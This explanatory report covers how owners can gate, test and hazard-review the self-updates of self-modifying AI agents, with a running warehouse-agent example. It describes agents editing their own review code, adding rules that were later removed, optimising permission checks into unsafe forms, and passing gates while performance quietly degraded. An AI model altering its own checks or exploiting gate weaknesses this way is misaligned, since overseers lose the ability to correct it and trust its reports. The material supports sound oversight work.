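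The panel blocked some changes, but we don't know whether they were the right ones, because the study doesn't report how many of them would have been fine or how many adopted changes later proved harmful. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that model reviewers can share the agent's blind spots, which is the problem of correlated mistakes again. They also followed only one agent and had no unchanging copy to compare it with. Ouroboros scored very high on several benchmarks, but those runs used fixed versions with self-modification of the core switched off, so the scores don't show that Hope's changes improved it.

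Hope's in-depth reviews of its own code kept failing because they contained more text than the model could read at once. The agent rewrote the program that selects the material so that it ranks files by how many others depend on them and keeps the highest-ranked. The repair seems sensible, but it changed what the agent's own reviews would look at, and a fault in a file that few others depend on could now be missed. Changes of this kind are one reason to consider a protected set.

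### What automated checks miss

AllPath's checks passed all 56 automatic revisions, but they would have passed any properly formatted trading rule, however unwise. The agent's proposals also had to meet similar conditions on submission, so a malformed one was unlikely to reach the final check. The checks were useful because they kept the strategy files consistent and the authorisation level fixed, but passing them is little evidence that the 56 changes were good.

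Some of AllPath's worst failures didn't involve a faulty revision. For several days, all four live strategies had the status "draft", so the system wasn't monitoring them and couldn't sell if prices collapsed. Every screen showed them as normal. The agent had been prevented from changing the status, but that didn't ensure the status was right. On another occasion, a broker's reply looked like a success but contained no order number, and the system recorded trades that had never happened. The operator found both problems by hand.

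Checks can also become out of date. In an experiment in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly revised small programs to make them cheaper to run. Some of these programs decided whether a user had permission to do something. One way to save money was to remember the answer and check again only when the user's access token, a kind of digital pass, changed. This passed every test. The experimenters then made it possible to withdraw permission without changing the token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe. The original program, which checked permission every time, still worked.

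The warehouse agent might make the same kind of saving by checking only once a week whether each supplier is still approved. That would be fine until the finance department started suspending suppliers midweek. The script and its test results wouldn't have changed.

Old results can keep a faulty version in use after better ones exist. In another part of the experiment, a search program stored many versions and chose among them by their recorded scores. After the change in permissions, it kept choosing unsafe versions in 22 of 48 histories, although a correct one was available in every case. When the experimenters rescored the stored versions with up-to-date tests and let the search continue, all 48 histories ended with a version that passed those tests, but separate tests found three of these final versions unsafe. An automatic approval should therefore expire when the tests or the agent's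 surroundings change, and an owner should expect even the new tests to miss some faults.

### Review after a change takes effect

Human review of AllPath's nightly revisions continued after the approval step was removed. The agent added 19 trading rules without approval, and the operator removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after they took effect. On 31 August, for example, the agent added the same rule for selling options to four strategies, and on 8 September the operator removed it from all four.

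A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since the operator sometimes reorganised a strategy for other reasons. The count may also be too low, because rules that the agent added near the end of the five weeks had less time to attract attention. Still, the operator removed more than half of the added rules. Waiting for approval had delayed changes by a median of 8.8 hours. Without that step, the rules that the operator would remove stayed in force for days, about 20 times as long as the delay.

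Whether that is a good exchange depends on what a change can do in eight days. If the warehouse agent rewrites the headings in its weekly report, the purchasing manager can restore the old ones whenever she notices. If it adds a rule that makes it buy two unnecessary pallets a day, 16 of them will be on the loading dock by the time she removes the rule.

Late review also has to lead to action. The permissions experiment included cases in which the current program was unsafe and every proposed replacement failed its tests. A gate that only rejects bad proposals leaves the faulty program running. There were 14 such cases with two of the models. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of them, while returning to the original restored it in all 14. The original was still correct in those cases, but an older version can be out of date, so Zhang and colleagues recommend testing it under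 current conditions and pausing the agent if nothing passes.

AllPath's late reviews happened because its operator was interested enough to keep reading the strategies. Many owners would not be, particularly after a few months without trouble. A plant can't count on that kind of curiosity either, so it sets dates for following up temporary changes. The gate could similarly send the owner a weekly list of automatic self-updates and undo any that nobody has confirmed within a set time, if it can do so safely.

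## What should a change have to pass before it applies automatically?

The automatic checks in the last section either covered only a revision's form or replayed a handful of old sessions. Lonkar proposes a fuller check, Evidence-Governed Evolution, which combines statistical tests, fixed rules and a limited trial. So far Lonkar has tried it only in simulation, without a real agent.

Suppose the owner's plan lets the warehouse agent change the weight its ranking rule gives to speed. The jump from 0.2 to 0.8 failed, so the agent now proposes 0.35. That change would go through seven steps before it became permanent.

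1. The gate freezes the proposal. It stores the exact text, which the agent can no longer edit. The owner has already fixed the measures, the margins and the method of analysis.
2. The gate replays fresh orders, which the agent did not use to develop the change, under both the old and the new rule.
3. It looks for a real gain. On at least one main measure, here the share of orders that arrive on time, the new version must beat the current one by a minimum amount $\delta$, say 5 percentage points.
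4. It looks for losses. On every protected ability, here keeping each order within budget, the new version may fall at most $\epsilon$ below a fixed reference version.
5. It runs fixed checks. The $5,000 ceiling must be unchanged, no file but the ranking rule may differ, and no supplier may get more than 30% of the orders. If one check fails, the gate rejects the change, however good its scores.
6. It releases the change to a small part of the warehouse's work.
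7. If the trial stays within limits set beforehand, the gate makes the change permanent.

Step 2 matters because an agent that tries many ideas will keep the one that happened to suit its practice cases. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in an image classifier trained in stages. The best of three candidates in the second round did 0.43 points better than its predecessor on the images used to choose it, but 0.02 points worse on fresh ones. If the agent learns from the gate's results which orders went badly and adjusts its proposal, the adjusted version needs to be tested on new orders. Ten orders delayed by the same strike count as roughly one piece of evidence.

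For step 5, Lonkar recommends checks that give the same answer every time, such as a list of permitted tools, and advises against relying on a trained classifier alone where a violation would be unacceptable. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system with several such safeguards, all in parts the agent cannot modify. One accepts only edits to the harness, and others isolate the agent's test runs and limit its network access. The paper still recommends that someone review the evolved code before use.

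### How large must the measured gain be?

Replaying orders gives an average difference between the two versions, and part of that difference is luck. Lonkar therefore has the gate work out the smallest gain that the evidence supports. Give each version a score from 0 to 1 on every order, and let $\bar d$ be the new version's average advantage over $n$ fresh orders. The gate subtracts an *evaluation radius*

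$$h^E = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}},$$

where $e$ is the probability of error that it accepts for this step. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded scores is likely to stray from its true value.

The scores may also be too high. Suppose the gate assumes that a replayed order would have arrived on the supplier's quoted delivery date. The new rule sends more orders to the fast supplier, which tends to deliver later than it quotes, so this assumption raises the new rule's score more than the old rule's. The error would cancel out if it raised both scores equally.

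To correct for this, the gate takes a separate sample of $m$ orders and scores them twice, once with the quick estimate and once with a slower *reference procedure*, such as looking up when comparable orders really arrived. Let $\bar w$ be the average amount by which the quick estimate overstates the new version's advantage. This average is uncertain too, so it gets its own *calibration radius*

$$h^b = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}},$$

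where $c$ is the accepted probability of error. For equal samples and error probabilities, the calibration radius is twice the evaluation radius, because the gap between two differences can range from −2 to 2. The lower bound on the true advantage is then

$$L = \bar d - h^E - (\bar w + h^b).$$

The change passes the test for a gain if $L \ge \delta$, and a test for losses if $L \ge -\epsilon$.

### An error budget for an agent that keeps proposing

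An agent can go on proposing changes until one passes by luck. If each useless proposal had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty would pass is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Lonkar's gate has an *error budget* $\alpha$ for the agent's whole lifetime and gives each successive proposal a smaller share of it. With $R$ tests per proposal, candidate $j$ gets

$$e = c = \frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}$$

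for each radius in each test. The shares add up to exactly $\alpha$, however many proposals follow, because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. A rejection doesn't reset the count.

The ranking rule has two tests, so $R = 2$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 5,000 orders in each sample, the radii are as follows.

| Candidate | Share of the error budget, per radius | Evaluation radius | Calibration radius | Total |
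|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0076 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.000076 | 0.062 | 0.123 | 0.185 |
| 100 | 0.00000076 | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.225 |

Suppose the quick estimate shows on-time deliveries rising by 28 points, and the calibration orders show that this estimate is 6 points too high. If the change is the agent's first proposal, its lower bound is $0.28 - 0.044 - (0.06 + 0.088) = 0.088$, which is above the 5-point minimum. If it is the agent's tenth, the same evidence gives a lower bound of $0.28 - 0.062 - (0.06 + 0.123) = 0.035$, and the gate rejects it.

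A change can fail the test for losses even if it loses nothing in the sample. Prices come from a list, so the owner could skip the correction for generous scoring. Even without it, if the new rule kept exactly as many sampled orders within budget as the reference version did, the lower bound for the first candidate would be −0.044, because 5,000 orders can't rule out a true fall of 4.4 points. A margin of 5 points would just allow that. The tenth candidate, with the same result, would have a lower bound of −0.062 and fail.

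An owner who finds this too strict could limit the number of proposals. If the agent could submit only ten per quarter and the 5% were split equally among them, the radii for all ten would be about 0.052 and 0.103. The promise would then cover only one quarter at a time, so the risk of a mistake over several years would be higher.

Collecting the samples can take far longer than reviewing the change. Lonkar calculates that a gate with three tests, designed to detect an effect 10 points above its threshold, needs 84,564 cases per test to accept the first candidate with reasonable certainty, and 158,247 for the tenth. Most of these are calibration cases. If the reference procedure were a member of staff looking up one order a minute, even 5,000 cases would take 83 hours, while a reviewer might read the proposed change in ten minutes. The full gate therefore makes sense mainly where cases are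 plentiful and a program can score the outcome. When a person has to score the outcome, reviewing the change itself will often be less work.

The cost also rises as the agent improves. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse a gate that requires enough gain on tasks the agent used to fail and limits the change on tasks it used to get right. Their gate treats all the change it permits on those successful tasks as a possible loss. If the agent fails a share $Z$ of its tasks, the permitted change is $D$ and the measurement errors total $\eta$, the gate can't confirm any improvement once the agent's average score reaches

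$$1 - (1 - Z)D - \eta.$$

With $Z = 0.05$, $D = 0.03$ and $\eta = 0.04$, that ceiling is about 0.93, so no further change to an agent that already scores 0.95 could pass. Better versions may well exist, but the owner would need larger samples or direct evidence of what each candidate loses to recognise them.

### Testing the gate in a simulation

Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed changes for each of several settings. About half the changes had a true gain of 0.25, and the rest had a true loss of 0.10. When the evaluator overstated every gain by 0.25, a gate without the correction adopted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the 3,000 series, while the corrected gate adopted none. The corrected gate also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good changes with 5,000 cases per sample, but accepted all of them with 20,000.

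A second simulation broke one of the gate's assumptions. The evaluator again overstated gains by 0.25, but the calibration cases came from conditions in which it overstated them by only 0.05. A change that did 0.10 of harm therefore appeared to bring 0.10 of benefit ($-0.10 + 0.25 - 0.05$), and the gate adopted at least one harmful change in each of the 3,000 series. Each sample already had 100,000 cases, so more data would not have helped. In the warehouse, this could happen if the owner calibrated the delivery estimates on quiet months and then used them to judge orders for December.

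In these simulations, the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold but can fail badly when one doesn't. Lonkar chose the gain and loss values, so the results don't measure how often real agents propose harmful changes.

### Small losses that add up

Step 4 uses a fixed reference version because small losses, each acceptable against the version before, can add up. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, which happens when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software, measuring the share of ill patients that the software detected and the share of healthy patients that it cleared. An update could lose up to 5 points on one measure if it improved on the other. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure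 and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Each update was acceptable compared with the last, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Twenty such updates would lower both by 12.5 points.

Comparing every update with the original version prevents that decline but allows a different one. In another simulation, the software improved at first, then alternately worsened and improved. A policy that compared updates only with the original version approved the bad ones too, because they were still acceptable by comparison. It did worst of the policies that tested updates. Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far.

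Lonkar keeps one reference version but lets the owner replace it after a *bridge test*, which checks that the new reference is at most $\rho$ worse than the old one on each protected ability. After several replacements, the total loss since the original reference can't exceed

$$\epsilon + \rho_1 + \rho_2 + \dots$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and four replacements at 0.02 each, the limit is 13 points. Replacing the reference requires a bridge test, which uses up some of the error budget. But replacing it after a run of improvements would help protect them, because later versions would have to perform acceptably against the improved agent.

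*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, shows small losses building up in real agents. Its system rewrote an agent's harness for up to 15 rounds, and its gate was meant to reject any edit that made the agent fail a task it had solved before. On customer-service tasks for a telephone company, the system added a "reminder" rule in each of five consecutive rounds. The agent's success rate rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders began to conflict with earlier ones. The sixth reminder also passed the gate, and the rate fell by 14 points to 80.7%. A model-based reviewer had flagged that the first five edits were all of the same kind, but it approved the sixth. The agent recovered two rounds later, after the system replaced the reminders with a different kind of change.

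The gate could easily miss these losses because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, it passes with probability $1 - (1-p)^2$. A fall in $p$ from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the chance of passing only from 0.99 to 0.91, so the agent could become much less reliable at a task and still pass most of the time.

A comparison with the version that scored 89.5% could have stopped the sixth reminder, given enough tasks, but it would not have stopped the drop from 100% to 94.7%, because 94.7% is still above 89.5%. Feng and colleagues found this same weakness in using an old version as the reference.

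On a more varied set of 103 research questions, an agent with a single harness fell from 73.8% in the fourth round to 49.5% in the fifteenth, through losses that were each too small for the gate to detect. When the system kept several variants of the harness and sent each question to the variant with the best record on similar questions, the agent finished at 87.4%. The Darwin Agent Team measured these scores on the tasks it used to develop the harness, so the improvements may be smaller on new tasks. The declines are harder to dismiss, because they happened on the same tasks the system was trying to improve.

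### What a gate kept out of a credit screen

Akhtyamov's simulation compares the same system with and without a gate. A program screens a lender's customers and flags those that have both a worrying name match and an owner with a large enough stake. Partway through, the supervisor reinterprets the rule, and the program starts to flag too many customers. A search procedure then proposes repairs. The simulation covers three kinds of reinterpretation at three levels of severity, with ten runs of each.

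The gate admitted a repair only if, on past cases, it reduced the type of error that had prompted it by a statistically clear amount and turned at most 0.5% of the previously correct answers into wrong ones. Of 7,449 proposals, the gate admitted 144, and none of them increased errors on the half of the past cases that the gate never used. In the version without the gate, a repair only had to reduce the errors visible in recent cases. That version admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of its 90 runs, the program ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

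The ungated version failed because nearly all false alarms came to light and most misses did not. The simulated analysts reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to flag fewer customers. One proposal would have stopped treating a formal listing as a reason to flag. It removed 287 false alarms and added only 4, but it made 864 previously correct answers wrong, 12.9% of the total, and the gate rejected it. The warehouse has the same imbalance. Surplus pallets are easy to see, but stock records don't show the customers who find an empty shelf and leave. An agent that learned only from visible mistakes would probably hold too little stock.

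The gate also blocked a correct repair. In the hardest case, the new rule counted an owner's *effective* stake, so that someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of another has a 20% stake in the second. Repairing the program changed its answer on many customers. The simulation flipped 2% of answers at random to imitate an unreliable agent, and with so many changed cases, these flips alone could exceed the 0.5% limit on losses. In five of the ten runs, the gate never accepted the correct repair. When Akhtyamov doubled the limit to 1%, the gate accepted the repair in all ten runs and let no harmful change through. A limit on losses should therefore allow for how much the agent's answers vary when nothing has changed, which the agent's owner can measure by running the same version twice.

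People also had to relabel the past cases the gate used to match the new interpretation. When Akhtyamov left them labelled under the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right.

The absence of harmful admissions is limited evidence that the gate works. Akhtyamov calls the test weak because the two halves of the past cases came from the same stream and followed the same rule, so a repair that passed on one half would nearly always pass on the other. The search procedure also wasn't a language model, and the correct repair was always among its options. The comparison with the ungated version is better evidence, since both versions had the same customers and the same ways of proposing repairs.

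### Tests that can stop early

Lonkar's formulas require the owner to fix the sample size in advance. If the gate checked the result after every hundred orders and stopped at the first favorable one, it would have many chances to pass a change by luck, and the true probability of error would be higher than stated. An *anytime-valid* test accounts for repeated checks, so the gate can check the result any number of times.

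Wu and colleagues use such a test in their Statistical Gödel Machine. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are rarely possible for systems that learn, so Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead.

The test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it, say half, that the new version will do better on the next case. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it and a draw leaves it alone. If the new version is really no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$, so the gate can adopt the change as soon as it does. For attempt $k$, one possible share of a total budget $\alpha$ is

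$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}.$$

With a 5% budget, the first proposal must reach 40, which takes ten straight wins. The tenth must reach 2,200, which takes nineteen straight wins. A clearly better version can pass after a few cases, but a slight improvement may take thousands.

Wu and colleagues let a program adjust its own settings for a numerical calculation in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. With only a quick screening test on eight cases, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that didn't help. With the full gate, none did, and the share of problems solved at the end was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the gate needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. When they required more accurate answers from the same calculation, quick screening made no mistakes, so the gate's extra comparisons brought no benefit. In both versions of the experiment, giving every proposal a fresh 5% allowance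 worked as well as the shrinking budget and took fewer comparisons. A lifetime budget is probably worth the extra comparisons only when an agent makes many proposals and most of them are useless.

This gate checks whether a changed version scores higher than the current one on a single measure. It has no list of protected abilities, so an owner would have to add one. The gate may also go indefinitely without adopting a change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a similar test into a larger design for coding agents but leaves open whether the combined system is safe. Sengupta left the gate for harness edits out of the live coding runs because it took too long, so this evidence doesn't show how such a gate performs on a working agent.

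All these guarantees assume the cases keep coming from the same source. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that standard methods for controlling errors over a long series of updates lose their guarantee when the data change. For the warehouse, a new product line or new suppliers would be a reason to suspend automatic approval until the owner has collected new test cases.

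### Changes that are harmless on their own

*SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that changes one component at a time and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, so any difference in results must come from that component. It stores each accepted edit with the evidence for it and the information needed to reverse it. This makes a bad result easy to trace, but edits to two components can each pass and still cause harm together.

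*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two updates that are harmless separately but not together. One adds Bob to the group of people who may see the company's bank accounts. The other adds a new account to the agent's memory. With both in place, Bob can access the new account.

Testing each update separately isn't enough, because updates that are safe alone can cause harm together. In one study, an agent evolved its memory, prompts, skills and tools with no attacker involved. Pairs of updates that were each safe and useful alone were unsafe together in 22 of 157 cases on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. There were also 18 sets of three updates that caused harm only when all three were active. The rates vary too much for an owner to use in planning, and they come from a single, fairly small model.

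Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has 20 items in each of three components, there are $3 \times 20^2 + 20^3 = 9{,}200$ ways to combine items from two or three of them. The gate should at least test each new update on top of all the earlier ones, but this will reveal a bad combination only if some test case uses those items together. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of which items might interact and check the agent's actions as it works. This left at most 1.27% of the combinations unsafe and required checking 20% to 34% of the actions. An owner could use such a monitor alongside the gate, since it can catch combinations that no test covered.

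### The trial release and the limits of rollback

A change that passes every test may still fail in use, so Lonkar has the gate release it on a small scale first (a *canary* release, in software engineering). The warehouse agent might use the new weight for packing materials only. The owner sets the limits beforehand, including how many orders the trial covers, what would end it and who can stop it. The agent may not modify the change during the trial, because the tests covered only the frozen version. Where even a few mistakes would be costly, the new version can run in *shadow mode*, working out what it would order while the old version places the real orders.

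A small trial limits the damage, but the owner also learns less from it. If a fault affects one order in 200 and the trial covers 300 orders, there is a $0.995^{300} \approx 22\%$ chance that the fault does not appear during the trial.

A gate can't protect an ability that nobody measures. The coding agents that began to accept requests for malicious programs had been learning from ordinary programming work, and a gate that scored only programming would have let those changes through. An average score can also hide a rare disaster. If a new stock formula slightly improves nearly every order but buys a thousand times too much in one order out of 10,000, that order lowers the average score by at most 0.0001. Lonkar recommends giving such events their own fixed limits. Here the $5,000 ceiling would prevent most of the damage, even though nobody designed it for that formula.

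If the trial goes wrong, the gate restores the old version. For the ranking rule that means changing 0.35 back to 0.2, but this doesn't remove any notes the agent may have written under the new rule, such as "the fast supplier always has cardboard". The owner therefore needs a copy of the agent's memory from before the trial, and should practise restoring it before relying on it.

Restoring files doesn't undo actions outside the agent, and some, such as an email telling one supplier what another charges, can't be undone at all. Lonkar advises owners to identify such actions before enabling a change and to put stricter controls on them. A delay is often the simplest control. If the harness held each order and email from the trial for two hours before sending it, the owner could cancel any that were waiting when the trial stopped.

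## How can a proposed self-update be reviewed for hazards?

Suppose the warehouse agent proposes to ignore any supplier note more than 30 days old, because one such note kept it buying cardboard from a more expensive supplier for months after a strike had ended. When the gate replays last year's orders, the new rule cuts costs without delaying deliveries. But the rule would also make the agent ignore an old note that prohibits reordering a heater the manufacturer recalled because it can catch fire. The tests score only cost and punctuality, so they count a cheap heater that arrives on time as a success.

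To find this danger before a change takes effect, someone has to carry out a *hazard review*, a structured search for ways the change could cause harm. Plants use several methods, which differ mainly in how reviewers come up with the questions they ask.

### Checklists and what-if questions

A checklist is a fixed set of questions that one person can answer in a few minutes. For changes to the agent's notes, the questions might be whether the change hides any information, who relies on that information, and whether the owner could reverse the change. To answer the first question, the reviewer would at least have to check which notes the 30-day rule hides.

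OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* warn that checklists work well for a stable process but less well after extensive change, because they may miss the newest parts. This is a serious weakness for an agent that changes itself every day. A checklist written in January will have no questions about email if the agent learned to send it in March. Someone should add a question whenever the agent gains an ability or a review finds a danger the checklist missed.

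In a *what-if* review, two or three people who know the work think up questions about the particular change, such as "What if nobody has written about a supplier for 30 days?" This method is more flexible than a checklist and often enough for a small change, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right question.

### A HAZOP of the 30-day rule

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) generates the questions more systematically. The method grew out of work at the British chemical company ICI in 1963. In *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, Haugen and Rausand explain that a team takes one part of a process at a time and writes down what that part should do. The team then combines each of the part's properties, such as flow or pressure, with guide words such as "no" and "reverse" to identify possible deviations. Applied to flow, these two words give no flow and liquid running backwards. For each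 deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether to act.

Engineers have since extended the method to written procedures and software, so it can also cover a rule about notes. The rule's intended function is for the agent to use the supplier notes that are still true.

| Guide word and deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
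| **No:** it uses no notes on a supplier | Nobody has written one for 30 days | It orders from a firm that went bankrupt in spring | The $5,000 ceiling limits each loss | Always keep the latest note on each supplier |
| **More:** it uses notes that no longer hold | Correcting a spelling mistake gives an old note a new date | It keeps paying strike prices | Monthly cost report | Count a note's age from the event, not the last edit |
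| **Less:** it misses notes that still hold | "Closed every August" dates from last August | Shelves empty in August | 12 days of spare stock | Keep yearly facts for at least a year |
| **Part of:** it knows a product's price but not its recall | The recall note is 14 months old | Customers buy a heater that can catch fire | None | Put recalls on a list that the ordering tool enforces |
| **Reverse:** it drops new notes and keeps old ones | The script confuses day and month | It follows advice that a later note corrected | None | Store every date in one format |
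| **Other than:** it ignores something that isn't a supplier note | The buyers' standing instructions are in the same folder | It orders from a suspended supplier | Finance refuses payment, but only after delivery | Restrict the rule to supplier notes |

A few ambiguous dates are enough to produce the result in the "reverse" row. Suppose notes are dated with the day first, but a script expects the month first. On 10 April, the script would read a note dated 03/04, written a week earlier, as 37 days old and ignore it. It would read a note dated 04/03, which is 37 days old, as a week old and keep it.

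The safeguards column shows that the old note was the only thing keeping the heater off the shelves, which was a weakness even before the agent proposed its rule. The review also suggests that age is a poor test of whether a note still holds, since delivery times may go out of date within a month and a recall may never do so. The reviewer could send the proposal back and ask for different expiry dates for different kinds of note, and the revised version would then need new tests.

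A fuller study would use more guide words, such as "as well as", which might lead someone to ask whether the agent also deletes the notes it ignores. Deleting them would make the change harder to reverse. Haugen and Rausand's worksheet also has a column for the person responsible for each action. If nobody is named there, an action such as "put recalls on a list" could easily be left undone.

### Broken parts and unsafe actions

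*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), which collects risk-management strategies for systems built on language models, describes *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) as a bottom-up method that considers how each component could fail and what would follow. For the 30-day rule, a reviewer would list the date field, the search script and the file of notes. If the date field is blank, for example, the script might treat the note as very old and hide it. FMEA suits a new tool with several parts that can break. It could easily miss the recall, because every part works correctly when a 14-month-old note disappears under a 30-day limit.

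*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe control actions, including those that occur when nothing has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of rental cars that stopped a ferry service in Washington State. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries and the devices both worked as designed, but the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the disabled cars had to wait for tow trucks.

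An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. It then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe and works out what might cause them. For the warehouse agent, the most important control action is placing an order.

| An order could be unsafe if the agent... | How the 30-day rule might cause this |
|---|---|
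| doesn't place it | It forgets that a supplier takes orders only by telephone, and sends an email that nobody reads |
| places it | It forgets the recall and buys the heater |
| places it too early or too late | It forgets the August closure and orders after the last lorry has left |
| stops it too soon or continues it too long | It forgets that a weekly order was only for the strike, and the order never ends |

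The last row describes a danger the HAZOP missed. A rule meant to keep the agent from following strike-time advice could also hide the note on when to stop.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that the older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. Independent trials would be better evidence, because Leveson developed the method and the handbook cites workshop presentations for these comparisons. STPA seems most useful when an update changes what the agent can command or what information it uses to decide. A HAZOP is a good choice when the reviewers can state clearly what the changed part should do.

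### How much does a HAZOP miss?

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 69 accidents and disturbances, most of them from seven Finnish plants. They judged that HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors beforehand. The figure was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. An agent's self-updates are mostly changes to information, so the lowest figure may be the most relevant, although nobody has repeated the study for agents.

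Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, report that studies done after accidents commonly find that only half of the important scenarios had been identified. That figure could understate the share of scenarios a HAZOP finds, because operators add safeguards against the ones it identifies, and those then cause fewer accidents. Suppose a plant has 100 equally likely accident scenarios. A team finds 90 of them, and new safeguards make those 90 ten times less likely. For every 10 accidents from the scenarios the team missed, there would be 9 from those it found. Investigators would find that the team had predicted only 47% of the accidents, even though it had identified 90% of the scenarios.

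Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, got much more favourable results when it had two equally expert teams study the same unit at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. But this comparison necessarily leaves out scenarios that both teams missed, and the teams may well have overlooked the same kinds of scenario.

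These figures measure different things, so the true rate is uncertain. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness. One reason, according to Elhosary (2024), is that HAZOP concentrates on single events rather than combinations. Reviewing self-updates one at a time has the same weakness. Primatech recommends that teams also consider the process as a whole. For an agent, this would mean occasionally applying the guide words to the entire harness.

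Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, advise plants to keep learning from near misses after a HAZOP study, and note that plants tend to repeat HAZOPs every five years. Repeating them may help, since *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) found that oil and gas facilities in Indonesia got better at identifying safeguards as they repeated their studies. Five years would be far too long for an agent that adopts several changes a day, so its owner might repeat the whole-harness review after every 100 updates.

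### Applying the methods to AI, and using AI to apply them

Some engineers already use hazard analysis on AI components. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a car feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. In a standard analysis of malfunctions, they gave unintended activation the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures. They then analysed what could go wrong without a malfunction, and found that the perception software might mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one, and the driver might let go while the car still needed steering. This is a worked example, not evidence from crashes, but it shows why a reviewer should look for hazards that can arise without a malfunction as well as those caused by one.

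Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, want developers to carry out hazard analysis for every product that uses machine learning. Because experienced analysts are scarce and the work is slow, they propose letting language models do part of an STPA while people oversee the critical steps. *ARGOS* (2026) points out that earlier systems of this kind start from a fixed list of a robot's functions, which doesn't exist for a robot that follows open-ended instructions. Reviewers of self-updates would find it easier to assess a change to one script, whose function they can write down, than a general note that might influence any future task.

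None of these studies reviewed a change that an agent proposed making to itself, so the case for using the methods on such changes rests on analogy.

Automated hazard analysis predates language models. Pasman and Rogers report that in tests of one rule-based system from around 2000, roughly 10% to 30% of the scenarios it produced were correct and useful. Taylor (2017), in *Automated HAZOP revisited*, drew on more than 30 years of experience and found that combining automated and manual analysis improved quality significantly but saved only limited work.

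*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several tests of language models. In one, four models generated HAZOP scenarios, and between 19% and 37% of the scenarios made sense. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

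Siddique's main concern is that reading a model's analysis first can make a reviewer worse at finding new dangers, however capable the model is. The reviewer may adopt the model's way of dividing up the problem, spend most of the time checking its list, and doubt any danger it left out. Managers may also allow less time for the review because the model finished in minutes. Siddique argues that these four effects multiply. If each left the reviewer with 80% of the remaining ability to find new dangers, the reviewer would keep only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$.

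Suppose a person working alone finds 60% of the dangers and a model finds 50%, independently of each other. If both work separately and then combine their lists, they find

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.5) = 80\%.$$

If the person reads the model's list first and keeps only 41% of that ability, the total falls to about 62%. Siddique derives the effect from theory and has not measured it in hazard reviews, but cites a field experiment with 758 consultants that is consistent with it. AI assistance lowered the consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. It takes little effort for reviewers to write down their own concerns before they open the model's analysis or the agent's explanation of its proposal.

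### Who should review the change?

Haugen and Rausand say that the leader of a HAZOP should have no responsibility for the process or its operation. One reason, according to Elhosary, is that designers may find it hard to be objective about shortcomings in their own designs. The agent should therefore supply information, such as a list of the notes its rule would hide, but should not choose the questions or decide when the review is complete.

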